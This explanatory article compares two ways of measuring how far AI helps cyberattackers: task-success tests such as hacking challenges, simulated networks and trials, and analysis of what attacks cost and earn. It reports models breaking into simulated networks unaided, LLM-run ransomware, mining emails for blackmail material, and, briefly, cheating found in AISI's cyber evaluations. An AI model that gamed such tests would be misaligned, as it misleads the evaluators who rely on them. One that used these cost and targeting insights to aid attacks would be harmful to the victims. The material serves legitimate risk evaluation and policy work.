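# Measuring AI misuse uplift by attacker costs and returns instead of task success

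## What misuse uplift means and the two ways of measuring it

Misuse uplift is the increase in an attacker's ability, output or gain that comes from using AI, compared with a stated baseline. A language model that helps a programmer find a bug can also help a criminal break into a company's network, so AI developers and governments try to measure uplift to help decide how widely to release such a model and under what restrictions. Researchers have looked for uplift in biological weapons, fraud and political influence campaigns, but most of the evidence on what attacks cost comes from hacking.

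Most tests measure whether a model, or a person using one, can complete an attack task. A newer approach measures how the model changes the cost of an attack, which targets are worth attacking, and how much the attacker earns. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Baseline, attacker and outcome

An uplift figure is a difference from a baseline, so it means little until its author names that baseline. The baseline may be an attacker with no AI, with a search engine, or with AI models that anyone can already download. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what it adds to the tools attackers already have, while a government asking how far AI has changed crime needs the comparison with no AI.

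Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies and found wide variation in what the comparison group could use. Some studies limit this group to basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software. Paskov and colleagues call the comparison group inside a study its "control condition" and use "baseline" only for the reference point for comparing results across studies and over time. Both are baselines in the broader sense, and studies need to state each of them.

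Baselines also change over time. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters anyone can download), matched the performance on narrow hacking tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved about four months earlier. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If open models stay about four months behind, a new model's uplift over freely available AI shrinks within months of release. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that leading models made after February 2026. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks like a small step from the last but the total change since the first one is large.

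Measured uplift depends on the attacker as much as on the baseline. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research institute RAND ran a trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the easiest sequence of tasks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI. Most of these estimates were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could explain them. Even so, a reader could conclude from this one trial that the uplift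 was 18 points, 5 points, a doubling of speed or nothing at all, depending on which participants and outcome they chose.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself. The trial's participants had used chatbots. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. This test had no human comparison group and used newer models, so it does not overturn the trial's estimate for the chatbots of 2025, but it does show how quickly such an estimate goes out of date.

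Real attackers vary far more than the volunteers in a trial. The operational capacity scale, commonly used to describe this range, runs from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable state institutions (OC5). A model that turns an amateur into a competent intruder may add very little for an intelligence service that already employs experts. Researchers also cannot recruit the people they most want to study. Paskov and colleagues point out that they rely on students and professionals instead. These people have different motives from criminals or spies and face different risks.

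Researchers differ most over which outcome to measure. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), separates "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. A criminal group that could already break into small firms, and can now break into ten times as many for the same money, has gained throughput. A test that measures only whether the group can break in would record no uplift.

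### The main kinds of test

An attack chain is the sequence of phases an attack passes through. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-phase version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares a malicious tool, delivers it, exploits a weakness, secures lasting access, sets up a channel for remote control, and carries out the objective, such as stealing data. The phases differ greatly in difficulty and cost. A phase that accounts for a large share of an attack's total cost is called a bottleneck.

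The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a hacking exercise in a sealed environment that a person or model passes by finding a hidden string called the flag. Even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, as AISI notes, while real intrusions require dozens of steps across many machines. A closer match to a real intrusion is a cyber range, a simulated network where a person or model can attempt a multi-step attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

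An uplift trial compares people who attempt attack tasks with AI and people who attempt them without it. The usual design, which RAND used, is the randomised controlled trial (RCT). It assigns participants to the two groups at random, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. These trials are slow and expensive to repeat because each one needs new participants, whereas researchers can rerun a CTF on a new model the day it appears.

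### Can it be done, and does it pay?

CTFs, ranges and trials mostly produce success rates, which show whether a task can be done but not what it costs. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 run out of 100, and each run costs $1. The model looks weak by success rate, but an attacker who keeps trying needs an average of 100 runs, or $100, per success. In general, if a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*.

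Suppose a second model succeeds half the time at $500 a run. Its success rate is fifty times the first model's, but each success costs $1,000 on average. If a target would yield $300, an attacker would make money with the first model, despite its lower success rate, and lose money with the second.

A short test would probably miss the first model's successes. At a 1 per cent success rate, ten runs produce no success about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Ten is a realistic number, since AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two ranges. An evaluator who saw ten failures might reasonably report that the model could not do the task.

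The arithmetic also has weak points, because it assumes that the attacker can retry freely, can recognise a success and loses only the price of the run when he fails. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders and they close the gap, he may never get a hundredth try. The success rate of a single attempt matters more than the average cost to a spy who wants one particular network and may get only one chance at it, while the average cost is closer to what a criminal cares about when he can choose among thousands of similar companies.

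Returns matter because attackers choose their targets. In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives the example of a 50-person software firm. Expert intruders rarely attack such a firm, even if its defences are poor, because their time is scarce and richer targets are available. Irregular calls this protection "attacker scarcity". If AI makes the expensive steps of an attack cheap, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences and the value of its data haven't changed. A model can have this effect without carrying out a whole attack, because a human can direct the operation and give the model only the steps that used to need a specialist.

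Rodriguez and colleagues argue similarly that the main risk from advanced models in hacking is a steep fall in the cost of attack phases that used to demand time or rare skill. They propose to track this much as statisticians track inflation, by assembling a basket of typical attacks and re-estimating what each would cost as models improve. Their own experiment measured solve rates instead of costs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, solved 11 of 50 challenges, and they inferred from such solve rates where costs might fall.

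Success at a task can also overstate a danger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails at almost no cost. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another monitoring group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never what limited attackers. If it made up 5 per cent of a campaign's cost, a model that did it for nothing could save the attacker at most 5 per cent. They acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the tools, which figures from 2023 cannot rule out.

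Success rates have another limit, which the strongest models have now reached. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range, a well-secured simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. They did so in every completed run, without human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, tested the earlier model on tasks involving real software and hardware. The model scored 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, and solved none in the top "Elite" tier. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

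The models achieved the Zero Energy results after AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking requests, and with no security team watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate, at 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12 completed runs respectively. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of $429 and 42.6 hours per solution for the older model and $168 and 15.4 hours for the newer one. Measuring only success rates would miss this fall of about 61 per cent in the cost of the same break-in.

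### Why safety frameworks depend on the measure

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, such as making the model refuse more requests, monitoring its use more closely or vetting the people who get access.

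A threshold like this depends on measurement, because nobody can tell from a model's design how well it can hack. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations of a forthcoming model and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out its "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Thesis9, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it released the model in November, and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. The test results therefore affected who could use the model and for what.

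A different test can therefore put the same model on the other side of the threshold. Part of the difference comes from capability elicitation, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or other prompts. The rest comes from what evaluators choose to measure. A developer would have found little uplift by relying on RAND's trial with chatbots, but a great deal by relying on its later test with agents. Once a model can complete an attack, a threshold based on that ability doesn't reflect any later fall in the attack's price, even though the lower price may be what brings the 50-person firm within reach.

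Evidence about uplift comes from hacking challenges and simulated networks, controlled trials with human participants, measured costs of attacks that AI models run, structured expert estimates, and records of what real attackers have done, spent and earned.

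## Theory: how costs and returns decide who gets attacked

A criminal who hacks for money has a reason to attack a target only if he expects to gain more than he spends. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) give a simple model of this in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. If an attack costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p*, and is worth *V* to the attacker when it succeeds, his expected payoff is *pV* − *C*.

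### The break-even value

Setting the payoff to zero and solving for *V* gives the break-even value, *V*∗ = *C*/*p*. A target must be worth at least this much to cover the expected cost of a successful attack. The target set consists of all targets worth more than *V*∗.

Suppose an attack costs $20,000 and works one time in ten. The break-even value is $20,000 / 0.1, or $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000 without changing the chance of success, the break-even value drops to $20,000.

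How many targets this adds depends on how value is distributed among them. Suppose the number of targets worth more than *v* falls as 1/*v*, so that doubling the value halves the count. If 1,000 companies are worth more than $200,000 to an attacker, then 10,000 are worth more than $20,000. The number of targets worth attacking would grow tenfold, but the measured success rate would stay at 10 per cent.

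The tenfold figure depends on the assumed 1/*v* curve. If the count fell as 1/*v*², the target set would grow a hundredfold, and if it fell as 1/√*v*, it would grow only about threefold. The 9,000 companies added on the 1/*v* curve are also poorer, worth about $51,000 each on average. Together they are worth as much as the 900 companies valued between $200,000 and $2 million, so the total value of the targets grows less than tenfold.

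In Guo and colleagues' model, an attack's chance of success rises with the attacker's spending and falls with the defender's. If the target is worth $100,000, spending another $1,000 is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. The researchers argue, but do not measure, that AI will make each extra dollar an attacker spends more effective, because AI automates work and attackers can reuse tools built for defence.

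The model also assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses. But Guo and colleagues note that a $1 million theft can cost a company far more than that in lost reputation and future revenue. The break-even value therefore predicts which victims a profit-seeking attacker will choose, but it does not measure the harm the attack causes.

### Four effects of a cheaper attack

When attacks become cheaper, existing attackers can make more attempts, which Rodriguez and colleagues count as throughput uplift. In the worked example, a gang with a $200,000 budget could afford a hundred attempts instead of ten, and expect ten successes instead of one.

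Cheaper attacks also draw in new attackers. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of future mobile networks, includes two costs that *pV* − *C* leaves out: the fixed cost of developing an attack, and the expected cost of being identified and facing a response. An attacker stays out unless his earnings cover both. In the paper's formula, halving the cost of effort doubles those earnings. If the two costs total $50,000, an attacker who would earn $30,000 stays out, but he enters when his earnings double to $60,000. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a more direct way for AI to add attackers, in which a model coaches an unskilled user through the steps of an attack.

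Attackers also reach new targets, as the break-even example showed. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, in which a language model runs the attack. One complete run cost about $0.70 in commercial model usage, and the paper argues that this low cost makes smaller victims worth extorting. The break-even value of a real attack would be higher, because the $0.70 excludes other expenses such as collecting the ransom.

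Finally, lower attack costs raise the return per victim. If an attack on a target worth $300,000 has a 10 per cent chance of success, cutting its cost from $20,000 to $2,000 raises the expected profit from $10,000 to $28,000. The return rises further if AI helps the attacker extract more from each victim.

These effects can occur separately, and different tests detect them. A trial with novices gives evidence about whether new attackers will appear, but little about how many more attempts an experienced gang will make. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes into "volume uplift", so twice as many attackers each making three times as many attempts is a sixfold rise. It uses "target uplift" for the move from small victims to larger and perhaps better-defended ones. AI could expand the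 set of targets in both directions, because a lower cost makes poorer targets worth attacking and a higher chance of success does the same for harder ones.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, developed much of this economic reasoning before language models existed, to explain why most internet users escape harm even though many neglect basic precautions. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he points out that not every user can face the attacker security engineers often assume, who tries every possible way in and needs only one weakness to succeed. There were about two billion users at the time, so even two million attackers would each have had a thousand users to deal with.

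Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, doubling that number adds very little to the cost, or *C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*). Mass phishing is the standard example. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, an attacker with infrastructure in place pays almost nothing extra to send ten million emails instead of five million. In a non-scalable attack, the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets because each one takes separate work, such as researching a particular person to write them a convincing message.

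*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares what $2,800 buys in a mass attack and in a targeted one. That sum pays for 350 million spam emails, or for one hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. To earn the same return, the targeted attacker needs about 900,000 times as much from each person as the spammer does. He therefore looks for assets whose value is both visible and concentrated among a few people, and Herley concludes that he ignores the vast majority of users.

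An attack can work on some people and still lose money overall. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of guessing people's passwords from their dogs' names. This might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

The attacker also has to find the people who would be profitable to attack. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows that the attacker must then find an observable feature about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. Without it, he spends his money on people who yield nothing. Herley compares these wasted attempts to the false positives of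 a medical or security test.

Cheaper attacks ease this problem. If the cost per attempt falls tenfold, the attacker can break even with one success in 200, and the feature needs to be only about 50 times more common. AI might also make such features easier to find, by reading large amounts of public information about possible victims. An attacker could then profit from a group of victims whom he previously could not afford to pick out.

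AI can do the work of tailoring an attack to each target for cents or dollars instead of hours of labour, but this does not make tailored attacks scalable in Herley's sense. A model that studies each victim uses computing time for each one, so the cost still grows with the number of targets. At $0.70 each, a million runs of the ransomware prototype would cost $700,000. Each run costs nearly 90,000 times as much as one of Herley's spam emails, though it also does far more.

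Herley's analysis covers attackers who want money. A spy agency or a saboteur may value a target for reasons unrelated to money, and may accept a loss on every operation. The break-even value is therefore a poor guide to which targets they will choose, although a lower cost per attack still lets them do more with the same budget.

### Tailored extortion and little-used software

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models weaken the limits Herley described. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. That cost is mostly fixed. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than breaking into one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers concentrate on popular software.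 Studying each of so many victims is impractical, so attackers use methods that work on almost anybody, such as locking files for ransom.

A language model could change both the cost of an attack and its return. It could make software with few users worth attacking by lowering the cost of finding weaknesses, and it could read a victim's files to find whatever that person would pay most to keep private. Carlini and colleagues describe this as combining breadth and depth, where attackers previously had to choose between attacking many people crudely and a few people carefully.

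To test the first idea, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported weaknesses in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity weakness.

Carlini and colleagues judged that this would not yet be profitable. Companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 for reports of similar flaws, and a flaw in a tiny extension is worth much less. The three extensions had fewer than 3,000 users between them, so the $270 search cost at least nine cents per user. That figure excludes the researchers' time. They had to verify every report themselves because the models they tried could not build a working demonstration.

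For the second idea, Carlini and colleagues used a public archive of about half a million emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, but nearly a third of its reports were wrong. A cheap language model found more than 600 with over 95 per cent accuracy, for between $60 and $100. They calculate that the extra spending would be profitable if a password were worth more than $0.40, assuming somebody removed the conventional tool's errors for free.

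The language model also worked in more languages than the conventional tool. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the conventional tool found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English. The language model's count varied by about 6 per cent across languages. An attacker using it could target speakers of those languages without writing new software for each language.

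A more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read all the emails that each of 150 employees had sent or received and worked out that one of them was having an affair with a colleague. A criminal could use this for blackmail, and no conventional scanner tries to find it. Processing the whole archive this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. Since the model found only one affair, the attacker would need that victim to pay several thousand dollars just to cover the processing cost.

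In another experiment, run under test conditions, a model used about $3 of computing to enter a $500 transfer on a bank's website. The researchers note that the real bank asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient. A success rate from this experiment would therefore overstate the danger, because the attacker would have spent $3 and received nothing.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that all these attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now", a qualification they base on falling prices. They cite estimates that the cost of a given level of model performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Another fall of that size would cut the cost of the $270 search to between 30 cents and $30.

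The attacks may also have become more practical since then because they may need less human labour. In 2025 the researchers had to check the reported flaws by hand. AISI has since found models that break into a simulated company network unaided, and if newer models can also confirm their own findings, attackers would need much less human labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) extends the argument to agents that search a breached network for its most valuable contents and adapt their actions to that victim. Neither paper shows that criminals earn more this way, which depends on how victims respond to demands.

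### Attacker scarcity

Irregular argues that skilled attackers are scarce. In the simple payoff model, a criminal attacks any profitable target, but an expert with limited time will pass up some of these for more profitable ones. A skilled team that can clear $50,000 a week by attacking large companies will ignore a small firm that would bring in $10,000 for a week's work, because the cost of attacking the small firm includes the $50,000 the team would give up.

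If a model supplies the scarce skill, the team can attack a firm like Irregular's 50-person example without giving up richer victims, so the forgone $50,000 is no longer part of the cost. The break-even value could then fall much further than it would from the saving in wages alone.

Large organisations also benefit from the scarcity of capable attackers. Irregular argues that they can plan for only a few serious attempts, because few groups can sustain an operation against a well-defended network. If attempts become more frequent, security staff may be the first part of the defence to fail, because they have to investigate the alerts that each attempt sets off. Each attempt could then become more likely to succeed, even if attackers are no more skilled.

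Irregular sells evaluations of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers that the danger is growing and needs measuring. Its post supports the claim with results from its own tests, such as a model's progress on an expert-level task in breaking cryptography. It gives no figures for what attacks cost or how many more firms have become worth attacking. The reasoning about scarce experts is sound without those figures, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

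Irregular also claims that attackers have a built-in advantage because they can choose the weakest point, while defenders must protect everything. Guo and colleagues make a similar argument. Florêncio and Herley's work suggests that this holds only when one determined attacker faces one organisation. Someone who attacks a whole population cannot profitably look for the weakest point in each member's defences, and his return depends on how well people protect themselves overall. Herley's ratio of a thousand users to each attacker assumed that attackers were people, so much depends on whether AI agents become cheap enough to give every small firm its own determined attacker.

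### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. In the worked example, the cost of an attack fell from $20,000 to $2,000. If better defences also cut the chance of success from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the break-even value would return to $200,000, and the target set would not grow. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) raises the general question of whether successful attacks become more or less frequent if investment in cyberattacks and in cybersecurity both double.

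Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can try again when an unreliable model fails, but a faulty automatic repair may break a system that people depend on. Installing repairs also takes time, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Over a longer period, they think the advantage may shift to defenders, who could get early access to new models, remove weaknesses systematically and build software with mathematically proven security properties.

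These gains will not reach everyone at the same speed. A large technology company may install a fix within days, while a small firm with no security staff may leave its systems unchanged for years. An attack's chance of success would then fall against the large company but stay at 10 per cent against the small firm. Small firms are also the ones that become worth attacking when the break-even value falls, so average progress in defence could hide a growing problem among them.

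Guo and colleagues add that rising costs may force some defenders to give up protections. Their formula compares the cost of defence with the loss from leaving something undefended, and treats that loss as certain. Herley's evidence that most careless users escape harm suggests that this assumption currently overstates the benefit of defence. A small firm that attackers ignore has little financial reason to spend on security until attackers expand their targets to include it.

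Better defence can also change what the remaining attackers do. The game-theoretic paper on mobile networks proves that, if other costs stay the same, stronger defences can only shrink the group of attackers who can profit from existing methods. But the worse those methods work, the more a capable attacker gains by inventing a new one. AI could encourage such invention by making it less costly. A defender might then see fewer attacks overall but more unfamiliar ones.

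### Competition between attackers

If AI makes attacks profitable for more people, attackers will sometimes pursue the same victims. An abstract published by TV Worldwide for one of Herley's talks lists this among the limits on attackers' income. Suppose five attackers pursue each target, all are equally likely to get there first, and only the first collects. Each attacker's chance of being paid falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If each attempt costs $2,000, the break-even value rises from $20,000 to $100,000. With ten attackers it returns to $200,000, which cancels the whole gain from cheaper attacks.

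Competition among attackers limits their earnings more than it limits harm. If five gangs attack a company, it may lose money to only one and still pay to repair the damage from the others. Competition should be weakest for newly profitable targets, since there are more of them and nobody has attacked them before. New attackers might therefore spread out to smaller victims instead of giving up.

### Cashing out and law enforcement

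Herley argues that turning access into money is usually much harder than breaking in, and gives stolen bank passwords as his main example. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need money mules, people who receive the stolen funds and send them on by a method that the bank cannot reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail. The supply of mules, not passwords, therefore limits how much the thieves can steal.

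The effect of cash-out costs on AI uplift depends on the form they take. If cashing out costs a flat $30,000 per success, the break-even value in the worked example falls from $230,000 to $50,000, and the target set grows 4.6-fold instead of tenfold. If the helpers take half the proceeds, the break-even value falls from $400,000 to $40,000, so the target set still grows tenfold. If the attacker can launder the proceeds of only 20 thefts a year, cheaper break-ins won't raise that limit, though he may be able to choose richer victims.

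Herley's argument is weaker for extortion, where the victim sends the money. Carlini and colleagues write that Bitcoin changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. Ransomware gangs paid in cryptocurrency do not need to get a transfer past the victim's bank, although they still have to turn the proceeds into money they can spend. AI that cuts the cost of breaking in is therefore likely to expand extortion more than theft from bank accounts.

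The risk of punishment adds a cost that AI does not necessarily reduce. Suppose each attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of a penalty that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid. That adds $5,000 to the expected cost of every attempt, however cheap the model is. The fall in the price of hacking then lowers the break-even value from $250,000 to $70,000, and the target set grows about 3.6 times. A criminal whom the police cannot reach does not face this cost, so his target set grows by the full ten times. Guo and colleagues expect stronger law enforcement to deter some attackers in the long run.

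## Tests of task success: hacking challenges, simulated networks and time horizons

Tests of task success estimate only one quantity in the payoff model, the chance *p* that an attack works. AISI has run such tests since 2023, and they supply most of the published evidence on how well AI models can hack.

### Scoring a hacking challenge

In a CTF evaluation, a program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer in a sealed environment and returns the results. The model continues until it submits the flag or reaches the evaluators' limit, which may be on turns (rounds of commands and results) or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A program can check the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt.

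AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 such tasks. The institute uses 70 of them to compare old and new models. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. The tasks test skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Each model gets five attempts per task because its results can vary between attempts, and AISI reports the average success rate at each experience level.

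No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Scores can be too low or too high. AISI warns that bugs in a test can make a model fail a task it could otherwise solve. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make a model seem more capable than it is. Reading the record of what the model did helps catch both problems.

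Some benchmarks also give credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to test Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent but never reached the most serious milestone, at which an attacker can run any code he likes. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Partial progress may be useless to an attacker who cannot finish the work himself.

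### "The Last Ones"

In a cyber range, a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. AISI's "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across four sections of a simulated corporate network. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, and tries to take over all of it. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI often sets for a CTF. AISI reports how many steps a model completes on average and how often it completes all 32.

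Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the joint test of Kimi K3, and AISI's findings on Claude Opus 5, which onyxdigital relayed in *It was in the system card*.

| Model | Published (2026) | Complete solves in ten attempts | Source |
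|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 8 | onyxdigital |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If three succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The expected cost per success is the cost per run divided by the success rate (*c*/*p*), so it is uncertain by a factor of almost ten, even if the evaluator knows exactly what each run costs.

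Ranges can also rank models differently from CTFs. GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones". It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The difference would matter to an attacker, who could supply one missing skill more easily than he could supervise the whole operation.

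### Success rates and computing budgets

Until late 2025, giving a model a larger budget rarely changed its score, because most models got stuck early and stayed stuck. AISI and Irregular then tested models released up to and including November 2025 with much larger budgets (50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates kept rising as budgets grew, especially for the newer models. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

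The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, about as many as all the earlier gains together.

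A success rate therefore depends partly on the evaluator's budget. One evaluator could stop at 2 million tokens and report that a model is weak, while another could continue to 50 million and report that the same model is dangerous, and both would have measured correctly. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, suggests that the raw score is enough if scores barely change with spending, but that the measure has to take spending into account if scores keep rising.

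A higher success rate does not always make each success cheaper. Suppose that AISI's 5 and 30 per cent referred to a single task, and that every run used its full budget. Each success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the small budget and 167 million with the large one, so an attacker would do better with many short runs. But the 5 per cent might instead come from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, in which case repeating short runs would never solve the harder ones. "The Last Ones" is an example of a harder task, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. An average over a suite cannot distinguish these cases, so evaluators have to calculate the cost for each task separately.

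AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success on difficult challenges at a range of budgets. The cost fell at first, as more runs succeeded, and then rose, because the extra tokens mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker who wanted to save money would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, whereas an evaluator looking for the model's highest possible success rate would use a much larger one.

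Runs with the same token limit can also differ greatly in price. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on "The Last Ones", but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run.

The budget effect is well supported for hacking, although AISI and Irregular ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. It may not apply to every kind of task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs.

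### Time horizons

Success rates from two test suites are hard to compare, because one suite may contain harder tasks. The time-horizon measure, which METR developed for software engineering, puts tasks on a common scale, the time a human expert needs to complete them. Evaluators run the model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon. If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of *h*, so a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish much faster.

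In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks. The best models had a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. Many of the human times were those of the first team to solve a challenge in a competition. A typical expert would need longer, so these times understated the tasks' length. Peters accepted that this could explain much of the gap between his horizons and METR's longer ones for software. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he added that he had given each model only one attempt per task.

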